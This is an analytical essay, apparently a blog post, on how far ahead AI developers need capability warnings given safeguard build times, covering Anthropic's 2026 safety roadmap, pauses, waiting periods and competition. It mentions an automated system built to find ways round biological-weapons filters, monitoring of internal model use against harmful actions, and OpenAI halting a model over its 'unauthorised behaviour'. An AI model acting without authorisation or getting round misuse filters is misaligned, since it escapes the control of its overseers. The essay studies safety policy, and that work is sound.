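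Suppose a developer tests every three months, takes one month to analyse the results and needs eight months to build the safeguards, so it needs 12 months' notice. If its models' time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in that period, and the warning has to go off at one eighth of the threshold (1/2³). If the horizon doubles every two months, it doubles six times, and the warning has to go off at one sixty-fourth. In general the fraction is 2^(−T/d), where T is the notice needed and d is the doubling time.

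Measurement error lowers the line further. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's 95 per cent interval was more than four times its central estimate, so a developer that wants to allow for that much error has to divide the line by four again. No developer defines a higher tier by time horizon, so the last column applies both lines to a hypothetical threshold of 160 hours, or one working month.

| Time horizon doubles every | Doublings in 12 months | Warning line | Warning line with a fourfold allowance for error | Both lines for a 160-hour threshold |
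|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 1/3.3 | 1/13 | 49 hours; 12 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 20 hours; 5 hours |
| 2 months | 6 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 2.5 hours; 38 minutes |

With a four-month doubling time, the simple warning line is at 20 hours, where METR no longer trusts its measurements. The line with the allowance is at 5 hours, which Opus 4.5 almost reached in late 2025 with 4 hours 49 minutes. At the same doubling time, models would go from that figure to 160 hours by about July 2027, so the warning would have come about 20 months ahead. If METR's central estimate was right, that was eight months earlier than necessary.

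The calculation also assumes steady growth, which is a poor assumption for automated AI research, where the danger is that progress speeds up. If the doubling time falls from four months to two after the first six months, a developer that set its line at one eighth gets nine months' notice instead of 12.

### How long the safeguards take

Eight months is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to build safeguards like those at the lower tier. In October 2024 Anthropic described the ASL-3 protections it was building, and seven months later it switched them on. Testing every three months is harder to sustain. Anthropic promised that interval in 2023, finished one round three days late, and then extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush elicitation. With six months between tests, the developer in the example needs 15 months' notice, and its warning line falls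 from 1/8 to about 1/13.

The higher tiers call for much stronger protection. For both CB-2 and automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard model weights at roughly level 4 of RAND's five security levels, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal them. Level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. Anthropic quotes RAND as calling this level "currently not possible" and likely to require help "from the national security community".

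The formula can't be applied to a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build, because its build time is unknown. If level 5 took five years to build and time horizons doubled every four months, they would double 15 times before it was ready. The warning for a 160-hour threshold would then have to come when models could manage only tasks of about 18 seconds. No test of dangerous ability could give a meaningful signal that early, so work on such slow safeguards has to begin without a warning.

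The level of security a company needs also depends on what other actors have agreed to. Anthropic reasons that developers would not have to defend their weights against anyone already bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. An effective agreement would therefore shorten the time needed to build safeguards.

### Anthropic's timetable

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It grades its progress in public but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. The table shows the status of the main goals as of the roadmap's 19 October 2026 update. Details of finished and abandoned goals come from Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*.

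| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An internal method that finds ways round the biological and chemical weapons filters as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| A small prototype of research under extreme security, with isolated networks | First phase 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
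| A prototype that checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Systematic checks that training follows the published principles for Claude's behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Automated investigation of attempts to misuse Claude | 1 January 2027 | Open |
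| A strong majority of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

In the same document, Anthropic thought it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. Three weeks later it declared its AI research threshold met. Its policy calls for complete records of AI development at this threshold, but the target date for those records was seven weeks after the declaration, and the target for the main security goal was almost eight months after. Anthropic based the declaration on models it expected to build, so the safeguards may still be in place before the most dangerous models are built, but the company had planned for the threshold to be met later.

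The isolated networks show how far build times can exceed the available notice. In May, Anthropic postponed its study of them to put its staff on more general security work. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. With a four-month doubling time, a safeguard that takes two years to build would need a warning at 1/64 of the threshold, even if testing and analysis took no time.

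AI can also speed up work on safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways round its biological weapons filters and compared it with the rewards programme it runs for outside testers. Across eight test questions and three generations of filters, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days, while the outside testers had taken weeks or months. These are Anthropic's own results, and it had not yet published the details.

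Faster safeguard work raises the warning line. If the time horizon doubles every two months but the build time falls from eight months to four, the developer needs eight months' notice, and the line rises from 1/64 to 1/16. But AI can do less to speed up building secure data centres or passing laws.

### What companies did once they had a warning

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. It cited ambiguous evidence, the political climate, and the concern that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It could have kept the promise by making ASL-4 easy to comply with, but thought that would defeat the purpose. Some commitments in the new policy apply only if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

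thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was left with "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". His objection is that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one.

Anthropic nevertheless delayed some of its work that autumn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the delays on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He described three of them, which some press accounts confused:

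- Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.
- It limited its staff's use of another frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse met a higher standard.

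Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the second and third delays but describes the six weeks as a delay to the release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay that makes clear the six weeks apply to pre-training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* also distinguishes the three delays.

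Each delay protects against a different danger. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, and limiting internal use guards against harmful actions by the model inside the company. Starting pre-training later gives engineers more time to secure the systems before there are new weights to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company also reports fixing over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

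Anthropic's longest reported delay came earlier in the year. Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). At the recent pace of progress, the time horizon doubles in about four months.

OpenAI's delays had more to do with how its models behaved than with their scores on capability tests. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later.

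### Waiting periods

Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The wait would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities and would initially be 60 to 90 days, though a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

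A waiting period would reduce the need for early warnings, because it would apply to every much stronger model, whether or not a test had shown a particular danger. Someone would still have to decide which models were "significantly" stronger, but that is easier to judge from general benchmarks than whether a model could replace a weapons specialist.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used a mathematical model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to estimate how long these measures would delay AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The 14-day wait would delay the same milestones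 by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout. The six-week delay to pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are midpoints of wide ranges.

Delaying pre-training by six weeks adds almost no notice before a threshold, because Anthropic's other research continues and the company can use any better methods found since November when pre-training starts in January. The six weeks are still useful for securing the next model's weights. Even the two months from the longer waiting period would only cut the notice needed in the first example from 12 months to 10, which raises the warning line from 1/8 to about 1/6.

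### A binding response, or a joint one?

Critics of the voluntary approach argue that a warning is of little use if nothing obliges the developer to respond. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough. Its prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay to pre-training of "more than a month", so what looked like a new safety measure in November was at least five weeks old. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But the blogger believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

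A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and was about to use its computers for later stages anyway. Another replied that faking such a public promise would be so serious that someone inside would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question. Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called them the key step in verifying any commitment about pace. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes them but complains that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised.

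The best evidence for binding commitments comes from Anthropic, which says its old policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, including the ASL-3 filters. But companies sometimes act on a warning without an obligation. Anthropic delayed pre-training when no rule required it to, and the date of the prospectus shows that it had decided on the delay before it declared its threshold met. However, the companies' voluntary delays lasted from two weeks to four months, while the safeguards in the example take eight months to build.

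Competition explains much of that gap. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company stopped improving its models for eight months while its rivals' time horizon doubled every four, the rivals' models could do tasks four times as long. After a six-week stop, they could do tasks about 27 per cent longer. A developer can therefore pause alone for a few weeks without falling far behind, but it can hardly wait for safeguards that it starts building only after a warning. It could commit to building them much earlier, which would take money and staff but wouldn't require it to stop improving its models.

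Longer pauses need a law or an agreement. Amodei proposes that regulators be able to block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. Johnson considered two ways of slowing development: limiting the computing power that goes into AI research, or stopping companies from training and deploying new models until they have matching safeguards. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland favours limits on computing power. He also supports giving the government the power to block models, but expects disputes over its decisions because the science of assessing risk is still weak. A limit on computing power would work even if the warning tests failed.

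American law alone would also leave Chinese developers free to catch up. The 12 months in the example would use up the longest lead Amodei mentions. He calls stopping AI development ["infeasible and undesirable"](https://darioamodei.com/post/we-must-pace-the-frontier-part-2), partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

 Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

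Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, far longer than the American lead, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. If Amodei is right, a domestic law and a fairly early warning might be enough. If Lifland is right, even a warning at one sixty-fourth of the threshold would come too late, because at a four-month doubling time it gives only two years' notice.

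If Congress took a year to pass a pacing law and developers then needed the 12 months in the example, the warning would have to come 24 months ahead, at 1/64 of the threshold instead of 1/8. Anthropic's deadline for publishing proposals on the pace of AI development, or explaining why it had decided not to, was 15 January 2027, nine weeks after it declared that its AI research threshold had been met.
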